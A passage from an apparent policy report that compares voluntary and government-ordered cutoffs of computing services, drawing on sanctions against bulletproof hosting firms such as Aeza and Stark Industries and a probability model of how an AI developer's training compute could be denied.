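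The order also harmed other people, who could take their complaints to the court. Within three days, two third parties had written to the judge about the effects. He asked the FTC for a plan to help innocent customers, and on 15 June, 13 days after the first order, he appointed a receiver to deal with their claims. Thirteen days is a long time for a business to be without its servers, but an innocent customer of McColo would have had no receiver at all.

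### Sanctions on Aeza and Stark Industries

Pricewert's machines were in the United States, where a judge had jurisdiction over them. In 2025 governments sanctioned two hosting firms that operated across borders and had many criminal customers.

On 1 July 2025, OFAC sanctioned the Russian firm Aeza Group, its British branch, two subsidiaries and four of its leaders, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*. The security firm Recorded Future (2025) saw Aeza start to move its American internet addresses within 24 hours of the sanctions.

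A German supplier, aurologic, helped Aeza stay online both after a British host chose to drop it and after the United States sanctioned it. The host, DataCamp, ended its contract in 2024, and Aeza replaced it with aurologic. In November 2025, four months after the American sanctions, about half of the address blocks of Aeza's British branch still reached the internet through aurologic. American sanctions do not directly bind a German company. Aurologic's chief executive said that Aeza Group was not its contractual customer and that the firm followed German law.

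Officials were also slow to follow up. A company linked to Aeza appeared within days of the listing, but the United States and Britain did not sanction it until November, according to Willkie (2025). In October 2026 investigators at Qurium, a digital rights group, reported finding Aeza's infrastructure under new names. *Семь бед — один ребрендинг* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the infrastructure had grown from 6,400 to 137,000 addresses in four years. More than half of that period came before the sanctions, so the figure does not show whether they slowed the growth.

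The European Union sanctioned Stark Industries, a hosting firm registered in Britain, on 20 May 2025. News of the plan had leaked 12 days earlier, and the firm had started moving equipment in April. Nine days after the sanctions, its parent company announced a new name and new ownership. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025) called the sanctions "largely ineffective". GreyNoise, which monitors internet traffic, found that malicious activity continued without a break as it moved to the successor's network between August and November.

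Stark's successor was a Dutch company, so EU law applied to it from the start, whereas Aeza could use a supplier outside American jurisdiction. The successor still stayed online for almost exactly a year after the sanctions, until Dutch investigators arrested two men and seized more than 800 servers on 18 May 2026 (Krebs on Security, 2026). The EU's problem was therefore more the time it took to enforce the sanctions against a firm with a new name than a lack of legal power.

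These findings probably make the sanctions look a little less effective than they were. Recorded Future and GreyNoise look for malicious servers, so they notice servers that stay online more easily than they notice customers who leave. Neither measured how much revenue the two sanctioned firms lost.

Pressure on such hosts can also fragment the market. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) describes how the decline of a few dominant firms led to many smaller ones. If the same happened with AI compute, a later order would have to cover more providers.

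### What carries over to AI training

Sablemere's rented chips do the computing, so losing them is more like losing a botnet's hijacked computers than losing the server that controls them. Mega-D, one of the larger botnets of 2009, had infected more than 250,000 computers. A control server only sends instructions, so a spammer who lost one at McColo still had the hijacked computers and could get the whole botnet back by setting up a new server.

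The recovery times after McColo and Pricewert are almost no help in estimating how long Sablemere would need to find 20,000 linked chips. No one has measured that in a public case. The hosting cases are a better guide to what would happen to a finished model, which is much easier to move.

Some lessons apply to equipment of any size. Stark used its warning to prepare, a reseller undid the McColo cutoff for a few hours, and both sanctioned firms continued under other names. An order against an AI laboratory could fail in the same ways. However, hosts that serve criminals expect to lose suppliers and plan for it, while most AI laboratories probably do not.

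Outsiders cannot count training runs the way they can count spam, so officials would need reports from providers, records of chip deliveries and perhaps data on electricity use. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a replacement cluster of 20,000 chips would draw about 30 megawatts. A foreign government could notice a new load of that size but could not tell from it whose model was running.

### Adding disguise and foreign supply to the refusal model

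In the earlier refusal model, the chance that n independent providers all refuse a customer is p^n, where p is the chance that any one of them refuses. An order should bring p close to one, because each provider has to refuse. But a provider can only refuse a customer it recognises, and a foreign provider may not have to refuse.

Let d be the probability that each domestic provider recognises the customer in disguise, and f the probability that some foreign provider will serve it. If these events are independent and every provider that recognises the customer obeys, the cutoff holds with probability:

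d^n × (1 − f)

With ten providers, d = 0.95 and f = 0.5, that is 0.60 × 0.5, or 30%. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody appears to have published measured values of d or f for AI compute. The table shows how the result changes for ten providers:

| Chance that each provider recognises the customer | f = 0.5 | f = 0.1 | f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17% | 31% | 35% |
| 95% | 30% | 54% | 60% |
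| 99% | 45% | 81% | 90% |

Raising d to 0.99 increases the chance of success from 30% to 45%, lowering f to 0.1 increases it to 54%, and doing both increases it to 81%. Both improvements are needed, because perfect recognition at home gives only 50% if f stays at 0.5, and closing off every foreign provider gives only 60% if d stays at 0.95.

Whether provider misses or foreign supply matters more depends on the number of providers. With ten, halving the chance that each provider misses the customer raises the cutoff's chance of working from 30% to 39%, and halving the foreign supply term, f, raises it to 45%. With 30 providers, the chance starts at 11%, and the same changes raise it to 23% and 16% respectively. Officials who want to stop a small job that dozens of firms could host should therefore work on recognizing the customer first. For a frontier training run, which few firms can host,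 they should probably start with foreign supply.

The value of f can also be high even when each foreign provider is unlikely to accept the customer. If each of five providers has an independent 13% chance of accepting, the chance that at least one does is about 50%. To bring f down to 10%, officials would have to reduce each provider's chance to about 2%.

The result also depends on the assumption that the providers' checks are independent. If a disguise fools either all ten domestic providers or none of them, the ten checks amount to one, and the cutoff holds with probability 0.95 × 0.5, or 47.5%. Government warnings could have a similar effect, because once one provider spots the disguise, officials can tell the other nine what to look for.

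Without an order, each provider has to recognise the customer and also choose to refuse it, so the formula in the same model becomes (p × d)^n × (1 − f), where d is the probability that a provider refuses a customer it has recognised. If d is 90%, the cutoff has a 10% chance of success, compared with 30% under an order. If d is 99%, the chance is 27%, so an order adds only three percentage points. An order is therefore most useful when some providers want to keep the customer. If nearly all of them already want to refuse, better identity checks and foreign cooperation would help more than a new legal power.

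The model counts any leak as a complete failure. That suits an attempt to contain model weights, since one leaked copy is enough to defeat it, but it is too strict for a training run. If Sablemere found 500 chips after losing 24,000, the cutoff would count as a failure, although Sablemere could not have continued its run. The formula also leaves out duration, so a cutoff that lasted four months would count the same as one that lasted an hour. For training, the chip-days lost are a better measure of success.

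### Voluntary denial and ordered cutoffs compared

The table combines the hosting cases with evidence from sanctions, export controls and refusals by cloud providers. The column for ordered cutoffs is partly a prediction, because no AI developer is known to have faced one.

| | Voluntary denial | Ordered cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A firm can act the same day, but may take a long time to decide. Microsoft took 50 days over Unit 8200, and McColo's suppliers acted after years of warnings. | Preparation can take weeks or longer. A sanctions listing then applies at once, but the draft cloud rule would allow 180 days. |
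| Coverage | One firm, plus any others that follow its example | Every provider in the jurisdiction, if it knows about the order and recognises the customer |
| Leakage | Any willing provider at home or abroad can take the customer. | Unrecognised accounts and foreign providers remain. Aeza kept a German supplier after the American listing. |
| Legality | Contracts usually allow it. An agreement among providers risks an antitrust case, and official pressure over a customer's views can violate the First Amendment. | It needs a legal power. The US government has strong powers over foreign customers but no clear one over domestic developers. |
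| Side effects | The firm loses revenue, the customer gets a warning if the firm deliberates in public, and bystanders may have nowhere to complain. | Many firms may close the wrong accounts at once, and foreign governments may retaliate. A court can hear bystanders' claims, but perhaps not for days or weeks. |
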